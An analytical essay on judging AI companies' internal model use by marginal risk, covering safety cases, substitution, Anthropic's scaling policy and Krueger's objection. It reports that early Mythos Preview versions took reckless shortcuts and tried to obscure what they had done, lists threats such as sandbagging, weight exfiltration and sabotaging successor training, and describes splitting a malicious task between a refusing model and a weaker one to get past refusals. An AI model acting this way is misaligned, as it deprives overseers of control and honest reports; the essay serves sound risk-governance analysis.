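# Marginal risk as a standard for judging internal AI deployment

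## Internal deployment, safety cases and marginal risk

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public has the same model. Leading AI companies use their newest models for their own coding, research and security work for weeks or months before any release, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposed judging whether such use is safe enough by its marginal risk, which is the risk that the deployment adds. A company should show that the use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose, but it need not show that the use carries no risk.

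Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether they include publicly available models. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the practice, covers only systems that nobody outside the developing organisation can use. Delaney and colleagues also count a public model that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The broader definition is more useful here, because a model that anyone can buy poses a different risk once it can edit the company's training code.

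### What sets internal use apart

AI developers' staff get access to a model before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. The known period of pre-release access to GPT-5 is shorter. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had access for three weeks before release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

Employees may also get a less restricted version of a model. A helpful-only model lacks the refusal training or filters of the public version. Developers need such versions for testing, since testers cannot measure a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them, but they also give employees a tool that the public lacks. Unlike customers' copies, an internal model may have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls, and model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.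 Few outsiders monitor internal use. Apollo Research warns that companies may discover what an internal system can do through everyday staff use instead of systematic testing.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* names three dangers that tests before a public launch do little to prevent: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Delaney and colleagues mostly set aside theft by outsiders, reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one.

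Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a new precaution. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version away from its agentic tools, in which a model acts on its own, while staff ran about a dozen quick checks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic had no plan to release the model generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

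Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Some of those versions took reckless shortcuts and at times tried to obscure what they had done. Anthropic attributes this to the model trying to finish its assigned task by unwanted means, rather than to a hidden goal. But the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, and the company acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

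The tools available to outsiders also changed. By late June, a system card from Anthropic (2026) described two configurations of a newer model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in October Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for access to Mythos 5.1. Comparing Mythos Preview with those tools would have given a different result in October than in February.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. For an internal model, the claim might be that a malicious employee could do no more with it than with public tools. The evidence might be a trial in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task on paper.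 The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, explains why results from a dozen volunteers over a few days are evidence of what a determined employee could do with months to spare.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats AI systems as acceptably safe if the estimated probability that they cause a catastrophe during a fixed deployment period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. It applies this standard to internal deployment as well as public release, and calls for lower thresholds for worse catastrophes. Delaney and colleagues take the term "safety case" from this paper but ask for a comparison instead of a threshold. They use the term to mean an organised assessment of the evidence that others can contest, and note that some industries use it for a higher standard of proof.

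### Absolute and marginal risk

A ceiling of 0.1% limits absolute risk: the whole risk a deployment poses after safeguards, whatever others do. Safeguards here means every measure that reduces risk, from filters and access limits to monitoring and security. Marginal risk is a difference between two probabilities in a stated baseline world, *b*:

**marginal risk = P(harm with the deployment, in *b*) − P(harm without the deployment, in *b*)**

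"Harm" has to mean a particular harm over a particular period, such as a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage within a year. The baseline needs a date and a list of the tools people already have, and what belongs on that list is disputed. No amount of testing changes the fact that one of the two probabilities always belongs to a world nobody will observe, because the company either deploys the model or does not.

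Suppose the probability of harm is 1.0% without the deployment and 1.2% with it. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, or one extra case in 500, which is a 20% increase over the baseline. A board will probably approve the deployment if it reads that risk rises by 0.2 percentage points, but may well stop it if it reads that risk rises by 20%. Both figures are correct, but neither includes the baseline. From a baseline of 0.01%, a 20% increase adds 0.002 percentage points, or one extra case in 50,000. From a baseline of 10%, adding 0.2 percentage points is an increase of only 2%. A safety case should give the probabilities with and without the deployment, so that readers can work out both the absolute and the relative increase.

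Absolute risk is the probability of harm that involves the company's model, so it differs from both probabilities in the formula, which also include harm from other sources. Suppose that 0.5 points of the earlier 1.2% come from attackers who use the internal model, and that 0.3 of those points would have happened anyway because the attackers would have managed just as well with a public model. The deployment's absolute risk is then 0.5%, and its marginal risk is 0.2 points. The marginal standard excludes the other 0.3 points, even though those harms involve the company's own system. The 0.2 points alone are twice the example threshold of Clymer and colleagues, so a deployment whose added risk looks small can still fail an absolute test.

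Companies mix absolute and comparative statements about risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that Mythos Preview causes harm on its own initiative, and puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". "Higher than for previous models" is not quite a marginal risk in the sense of the formula, because it compares the model with its predecessors rather than with a world in which Anthropic leaves the new model switched off.

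### Scores, uplift and the probability of harm

Nobody measures the probabilities in the formula directly. Developers have benchmark scores and, less often, results from trials with people, and readers can easily mistake either for a measure of risk. The Mythos Preview system card contains all three for biology, and they are worth distinguishing.

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. On a virology benchmark whose questions include images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 0.483. Human experts averaged 0.221. The benchmark shows a real difference in what the two models can answer, but it doesn't involve a person trying to carry out a plan.

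Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a comparator, which is another model or tool. Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons background 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Twelve participants with a helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 averaged by ten participants with Opus 4.6. Readers should be cautious about this ranking because the groups were small and participants in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those with Opus 4.6, though they could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

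Estimating the probability of harm from these results requires a further inference. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. Even someone with a flawless protocol would still have difficult laboratory work to do. Anthropic says that how measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and operational constraints, all of which are hard to quantify.

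Uplift can be a poor measure of risk. Suppose an internal model doubles a malicious employee's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and the chance that any employee tries in a given year is one in 1,000. The yearly probability of harm then rises by only 0.001 percentage points. A company may also raise the risk considerably without changing its model's benchmark scores, for example by removing the filters from its public model and giving it access to the training cluster.

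### Where the idea comes from

Transport engineers in Europe were using a comparative standard before AI companies needed one. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. French regulation has a similar principle called GAME, or "globally at least equivalent". According to *General documents* from STRMTG, the French state body for guided transport safety, this principle is in the decree on guided public transport, which covers systems such as metros and trams. STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* describes how to demonstrate the same principle for automated road vehicles.

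The analogy is limited because GAMAB compares one system with another, and the new tram often replaces the old one, whereas an internal AI model is usually added to public models that stay in use. A second tram line that is exactly as safe as the first still adds accidents to the city's total. Similarly, a model can be no more dangerous than its comparator and still have a marginal risk above zero. Lee and colleagues describe the typical comparative claim for AI as "no worse than baseline", which can mean either that the model is no more dangerous than its comparator or that deploying it adds no risk.

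In AI policy, the debate over marginal risk developed around open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia, describes a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models against closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this advice into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of that risk already exists and which defences are in place, and looks for evidence of the risk that open models add. The analyst then judges how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

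"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet, and a study that doesn't check what is already available online cannot show that the model made anything worse. The paper found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier misuse studies. In its own trial runs of the method, it found that the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Two years later, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious software flaws, so a safety case written now could not rely on the 2024 finding of low marginal risk in that area.

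Kapoor and colleagues studied deliberate misuse by people and set aside AI takeover scenarios. They also warned that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### The proposed standard

Delaney and colleagues apply the idea to internal deployment in their April 2026 guide, written mainly for the evaluation and safety teams of AI companies. They say a company should argue that its internal deployment does not pose "meaningfully greater *marginal* risk" than publicly available AI systems and other tools. Marginal risk is already a difference, so the sensible reading is that the deployment should add no meaningful risk to what those tools already make possible, though the guide sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully". The argument then depends on how internal use differs from public release, namely in its stronger capabilities,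 wider access and weaker filters.

The guide requires separate arguments for two threat vectors, or routes to harm. Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative, not an ordinary bug. Examples include deliberately underperforming in a test, copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging the training of its successor. An insider threat is harm by an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters an internal model, possibly in league with a foreign government. The guide goes beyond Kapoor and colleagues by applying a method designed for human misuse to the model's own conduct.

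For each route the guide examines three risk factors, in a scheme that it credits to METR.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous misbehaviour** | Can the model do the harm, and do it covertly? | Is the model inclined to act against its developer's intentions? | Do its permissions and the monitoring leave room to act undetected? |
| **Insider threat** | How much does the internal model add to what the person could do with public tools? | Is anyone with access inclined to cause harm? | Who has access, at what level, and would the company notice misuse? |

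Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so in principle a company could base its safety case on the absence of any one of them. Delaney and colleagues advise against this. Arguments from lack of means become weaker as models improve. Arguments from lack of opportunity are strongest when people regularly try to break the controls, but a sufficiently capable model may find weaknesses that those people missed. Delaney and colleagues expect safety cases to depend mostly on lack of motive in the long run, but motive is also difficult to measure because models sometimes behave well only when they are being tested. Clymer and colleagues had predicted much the same shift two years earlier, with developers arguing first that their systems are incapable of causing catastrophe, then that controls contain them, and later that the systems can be trusted.

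The comparison with public tools fits an insider's means better than it fits the table's other cells, because a company can give one group of people the internal model and another group a public one, then measure the difference in their results.

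## Why a safety case may argue from marginal risk, and when it may not

A safety case may argue from marginal risk when the harm would happen anyway by other means. This is often true when an employee wants information that public models already provide. The argument mostly fails when a model misbehaves on its own, because any harm it causes adds to the harm from misbehaving models at other companies instead of replacing it.

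### The argument for the standard

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can show that an internal deployment carries no risk at all.
2. Some risk of the same harms exists already, because people can use public AI systems and other tools.
3. Ending the internal deployment would leave that existing risk in place.
4. The safety case should therefore address the risk that the internal deployment adds.

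Delaney and colleagues give a shorter version of this argument and don't spell out the third step. The argument is hard to fault on what to measure. If an employee can get a dangerous protocol from a public chatbot, switching off the internal model won't prevent them from getting it.

The argument alone does not establish that a deployment with a small added risk is acceptable. The company also needs the premise that it is responsible only for the difference its own deployment makes, which critics and some courts reject. The third step, which concerns the risk from public tools, also leaves open whether the internal model's own risk replaces part of that risk or adds to it.

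There is also a practical reason to compare risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often work from historical rates of component failure. AI developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from expert opinion.

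Comparing two models on the same tasks requires no accident statistics. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss, the company's downloadable model, with three downloadable competitors and with closed models. Across their evaluations, gpt-oss performed about as well as OpenAI's own o3 and better than DeepSeek R1-0528. The researchers reported this ranking but declined to make a final determination of how risky the release was.

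The advantage is smaller than it looks, because an analyst still has to know how many people will attempt an attack and how often a capable attempt succeeds to turn a difference in test results into a difference in the probability of harm. Those same unknowns make absolute risk hard to estimate. They stop mattering only when the model gives attackers no additional help, since zero extra help multiplied by any number of attempts is zero. Comparison therefore supports the claim that a model adds no risk much better than the claim that it adds a little.

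### Substitution

Even a finding of equal ability supports a claim of no added risk only if the harm would happen without the internal model. The substitution argument holds that it would, because an attacker without access to that model would use something else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They judge the added risk of such a model minimal if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They add that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

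The argument can be put as a formula. Let *s* be the share of the harm involving the internal model that would have happened without it. Provided the deployment does not itself prevent any harm,

**marginal risk = absolute risk × (1 − *s*)**

In the earlier example, the absolute risk was 0.5% and *s*, the share of the harm that would have happened anyway, was 60%, so the marginal risk was 0.2 percentage points. If *s* were only 10%, the same deployment of the same model would add 0.45 points. A safety case that reports only the marginal risk leaves out the assumption on which it mostly depends. The value of *s* is usually a guess about what people would do in a situation they are not in.

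### Would an employee use something else?

Williams and colleagues examined policies that let a company weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. They argue that total misuse risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The list assumes that the two models are equally capable, and they do not present it as complete.

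The conditions carry over to internal deployment if the public tools an employee could use at home take the place of the competitor's model.

Awareness is the easiest condition for an insider to meet. Williams and colleagues worry that someone who does not know which model is most dangerous will pick a famous but weaker one. However, people who build models for a living follow other companies' releases. The exception is an employee who works with a helpful-only model all day and was not looking for help. They may discover by accident what it will explain, and might never have gone to the trouble of finding an open-weight model without refusals.

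How easily an employee can switch depends on what they want. A public chatbot is cheap, but it refuses many dangerous requests and its provider can close the account. An open-weight model has no provider who can cut off a user. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk from those models. But they also point out that once a skilled team has removed the safeguards, it can publish the altered model for anyone to download.

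An AI engineer has the expertise and can rent the hardware, so switching to a public model is probably easy for many insiders. It may even be attractive, because an employer cannot log what runs on a rented machine. This supports the substitution argument, especially where monitoring at work is good. But the argument assumes that the public model is equally capable, so it fails for models that can do things no public model can, and those are the models for which companies most need safety cases. Switching to a public tool also doesn't give an employee access to the company's training code.

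### Combining models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether attackers gain from using two models together. Many malicious tasks have a hard part that is harmless by itself and a malicious part that is easy. An attacker can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and the malicious part to a weaker model that rarely refuses.

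The aim of one experiment was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Its 300 tasks paired each of 100 programming questions with three possible flaws. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, wrote each program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker open-weight model edited the flaw in.

| Weaker model | Success alone (better of two methods) | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
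| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% because it nearly always refused. Splitting the task without a second model only raised Llama 2 70B's score from 2.0% to 3.3%. The gain came from combining models, and it varied greatly from pair to pair. A second experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, used a different method. Opus solved related harmless problems, which Mixtral 8x7B then used as examples, and Mixtral's score rose from 11% alone to about 22%.

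These percentages are out of date and were never precise, since one language model wrote the tasks and another graded the results, but how they combine still matters for designing a comparison. Tested separately, Opus would have looked safer than Llama 2 70B, with a success rate of 0% against 3%. Yet giving Opus to someone who already had Llama 2 70B raised their success rate by about 39 percentage points. A company that tests its internal model against a public model can make the same mistake. It should compare an employee who has public tools with an employee who has those tools and the internal model.

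An employee could have the company's internal model solve the hard, innocent-looking parts of a harmful task at work, then finish the task at home with an open-weight model. The company's logs would contain only ordinary requests. This trick matters more where the company has left refusal training in place and relies on it. An employee with a helpful-only model has less need to combine models, because that model is capable and doesn't refuse.

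Jones and colleagues also suggest, though they did not test it, that people could combine models that have different tools or information. An internal model with access to the company's systems could be one of these. An employee might ask it to summarise how a security system behaves, which is a normal question at work, and take the answer to another model. Refusal rates are therefore weak evidence that an internal model adds no risk.

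Newer evidence suggests that attackers do use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of cases, including an influence operation of likely Russian origin that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A later instalment (2026) again described threat actors using different models at different points in their work. These attackers were outside OpenAI, and the cases don't establish how much the extra models helped them. But the cases make it difficult to assume that an attacker with one model has no use for another.

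Errors in these comparisons tend to favour the company. If it overrates a public model, it will understate the risk its own model adds, and Williams and colleagues expect bias and competitive pressure to encourage this mistake. Developers struggle to judge even their own systems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model required them. A substitution argument is most convincing when the company has used the public model itself, with the filters removed, and got the same dangerous result from start to finish.

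### Risks that add up

Substitution requires a person who would otherwise use another tool. When a model does harm on its own initiative, there is no such person. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop it. They say that having two such models could double the probability.

If the risks are independent, the increase is very slightly less than double. With *n* deployments, each with risk *p*, the chance that at least one causes the harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last deployment adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, its own risk multiplied by the chance that none of the others causes the harm.

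| Number of deployments | Total risk at 1% each | Added by the last | Total risk at 80% each | Added by the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | 80% | 80 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 96% | 16 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

If two deployments each carry an independent 1% risk, the second adds 99% of its absolute risk to the total, so a company cannot use a competitor's 1% to excuse its own. For autonomous misbehaviour, a correctly applied marginal standard gives nearly the same result as an absolute one as long as the risks are small and independent, and a safety case should state the absolute risk. The case for doing so is even stronger for sabotage inside the company, because a public model without access to the company's systems cannot substitute for a model that has it.

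Independence is probably a poor assumption, because developers build their models in similar ways. If two models share a flaw, they will tend to fail together, and the second adds less to the chance that at least one fails. In the extreme case where both fail or neither does, two 1% risks still combine to 1%, and the second deployment appears to add nothing. But Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify one another's behaviour or exchange code and strategies, in which case the total risk could exceed the sum of the separate risks.

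Accidents among ordinary users, such as when a model gives bad health advice or contributes to someone's mental breakdown, add up because the number of victims grows with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues use this to argue against companies relaxing safeguards on public products. This argument matters less for a model that only a few thousand employees can use.

The right-hand side of the table has the opposite problem. Suppose three developers each carry an independent 80% risk of causing the same catastrophe. The third raises the total risk only from 96% to 99.2%, so its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points. Each developer can make the same calculation about itself, taking the other two as given. Their marginal risks then sum to 9.6 points, so almost 90 points of the total risk are missing from all three safety cases, although all of the risk would disappear if the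 three stopped together. Marginal risk understates a developer's part in the danger most when the danger is greatest. If each developer's risk were 1%, the three marginal risks would sum to 2.94 points out of a total of 2.97.

Part of this comes from counting only whether a catastrophe happens at all. Unlike human extinction, a billion-dollar cyberattack can happen more than once, so the expected number of attacks is a better measure of that risk. If three developers each have an 80% chance of causing one attack, they cause 2.4 attacks on average, and the third developer adds 0.8, as much as each of the others.

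### Krueger's objection

David Scott Krueger, an AI professor, rejected marginal risk outright in a 2026 essay. He founded Evitable, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In the essay, he asks readers to imagine a laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Krueger argues that learning of another laboratory that is just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

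He is right about the laboratory, but a correct calculation of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic in a year. Two independent ones have a 21.4% chance, so the second adds 10 points, nearly as much as it would alone. The first laboratory's risk does not excuse the second's, because a leak from one does not replace a leak from the other. The analogy is a good objection to arguing from marginal risk without checking whether one risk replaces another, but a weaker objection to measuring marginal risk at all.

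Biosecurity has a milder version of the reasoning that Krueger condemns. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people in the field sometimes treat the added risk from another laboratory as relatively low, but that the field is under strict regulation that frontier AI lacks. By contrast, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

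Krueger's essay also includes an argument that is not settled by arithmetic. He writes that developers should be agreeing with each other not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that a rule judging each developer against the others makes the bad collective outcome look normal. He adds that because the baseline moves, a developer can keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller steps.

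One commenter on the essay objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by saying their marginal risk is small; people build it because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was attacking marginal risk as an institution, whatever the motives of particular people. His argument is the stronger one when applied to internal deployment, because a reporting standard is an institution and will apply to companies with all sorts of motives. The benefits the commenter describes are relevant to whether a company should accept a risk and deploy, but they don't belong in the estimate of how large the risk is.

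Krueger had reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. Another reply corrected this with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI would decide the outcome, and it would have a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is then 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total.

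Krueger accepted the correction and amended the essay, noting that correlation between projects would also shrink the marginal figure, and that having more developers might increase competition and risk-taking. The commenter agreed that such a calculation leaves out any chance of coordination. The correction means that a developer in a disastrous situation can report an even smaller added risk than Krueger had supposed, so a safety case that uses the marginal standard for a shared catastrophic risk needs to give the total risk as well.

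### Who answers for harm that would have happened anyway

Delaney and colleagues compare internal use with public tools, many of which are other companies' products. Under a substitution argument, what one company may do depends partly on how careful the others have been. Microsoft's framework takes account of the uplift a model gives beyond currently available tools, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this for making Microsoft's risk assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

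Lawyers use a "but-for" test to ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Marginal risk applies the same test to probabilities, so it has the same weakness when several contributors are involved.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could correctly say that its marginal contribution was zero, because the other four also failed to protect the worker and he would have fallen ill anyway. Yet the five companies together caused the disease, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold every one of them liable.

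The analogy fits an employee who combines an internal model with a public one, since both contribute to the result. It fits less well if the employee uses only the internal model when an equally good public one is available. The claim that the public model would have worked just as well is then an even weaker excuse.

Williams and colleagues treat liability as a real possibility but leave the full legal analysis to others. They think the legal case against a company may be particularly strong if it recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and later weakened them because a competitor had done less, since the company could no longer call the harm unforeseeable. A safety case that describes a danger and dismisses it on the grounds that public tools pose the same one could be evidence against the company, because it would be a dated record that the company foresaw the danger.

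## What company frameworks and laws allow

A company that wants to argue from marginal risk should first check whether its safety framework allows that argument, because some laws now hold developers to the frameworks they publish. Most frameworks let a company compare its model with existing tools when it judges how dangerous the model is. Fewer let it weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, and those that do usually attach conditions.

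For a particular deployment, a reviewer can ask:

1. Which version of the framework was in force when the company began using the model internally?
2. Does that version cover internal use, and does it cover the harm in question?
3. With what does it compare the model: the company's own earlier models, competitors' models or all public tools?
4. Does the comparison help to rate the danger, or does it excuse weaker safeguards?
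5. What must the company disclose, and who must approve?

Under many frameworks, a model that gives weapons advice also available in any university library never reaches the danger threshold, so the company owes no special safeguards. If a model does cross the threshold, the company needs a separate clause to relax its safeguards on the grounds that a competitor sells something just as dangerous. Williams and colleagues object to lowering safeguards when a competitor lowers its own, but they still think it generally sensible to measure risk against a baseline, such as a person with no AI model.

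### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The standard was absolute except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A competitor's poor filters would not have counted as such an emergency. In an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

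The October 2024 version had a much wider exception, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept. It applied if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

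That footnote rested on the assumption that one model's harm replaces the other's, which a safety case would have to prove. It also set no limit on how far the safeguards could be lowered. The exception could cover internal use, since the required safeguards applied to employees as well as customers.

Version 2.2 also did not fully cover insider threats. Its security standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. A safety case could therefore meet the standard without covering the people best placed to do harm. Delaney and colleagues found the same exclusion in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026.

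### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The latest of these revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes earlier versions with notes on what changed, so a reviewer can match a decision to the version in force when it was made (Anthropic, 2026).

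Under version 3.4, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for every threat the framework covers. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can add a marginal risk argument to this analysis but cannot use one in its place. If a model poses significant absolute risk, Anthropic must acknowledge this even if it thinks its own contribution to the total is limited.

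Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This definition is narrower than the standard of Delaney and colleagues, which also includes other kinds of public tools in the comparison.

Extra duties apply when Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Its Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months, must then also describe:

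- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, now and in future
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then tell the Board. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

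These are real constraints that the 2024 footnote lacked. But Anthropic does not define "high", "partly" or "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer therefore helps to decide whether two people, including the officer, lose sole authority over the decision. The four disclosures also do not require an estimate of how much of the harm would have happened anyway, and a substitution argument depends mostly on that estimate.

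An appendix rules out the marginal argument in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, Anthropic's term for one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary. The marginal argument therefore remains available only when a competitor is close behind and less careful, or when Anthropic cannot tell.

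### Which internal models the policy covers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. The report does not have to cover an internal model whose only new danger is that it could help an employee with a biological weapon, so an insider-threat case for that model may need to go beyond what the policy requires.

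For models that cross the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument should account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for employees who alter a model without permission. Anthropic thinks this will probably require controls that even the chief executive cannot get around. It does not promise to meet the recommendation alone, but it plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and models.

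*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in a system card that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where research is heading.

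This distinction affects Anthropic's obligations. A company-wide acceleration in progress can meet the threshold without any single model doing so, but the competitor commitments and the rule requiring outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report apply to highly capable *models*. Anthropic could therefore have met its most serious threshold without triggering these duties. A safety case for a model deployed after 10 November should state whether Anthropic considers that model highly capable.

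### The collective-action argument

Anthropic dropped its old absolute commitment because it reasons that the total risk depends on several developers. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends that every developer do. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

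The argument is about whether a careful company should stop developing models, so it supports continued development better than it supports any particular internal deployment. A reckless competitor may be a reason for Anthropic to keep training models, but not to give them unmonitored access to training code, which would add a risk of sabotage at Anthropic whatever the competitor did. Logging what internal models do also slows a company much less than a pause would, so the fear of falling behind is a weak excuse for not doing it.

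The argument also relies on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and the claim is about benefits, so it should not lower the estimate of the risk.

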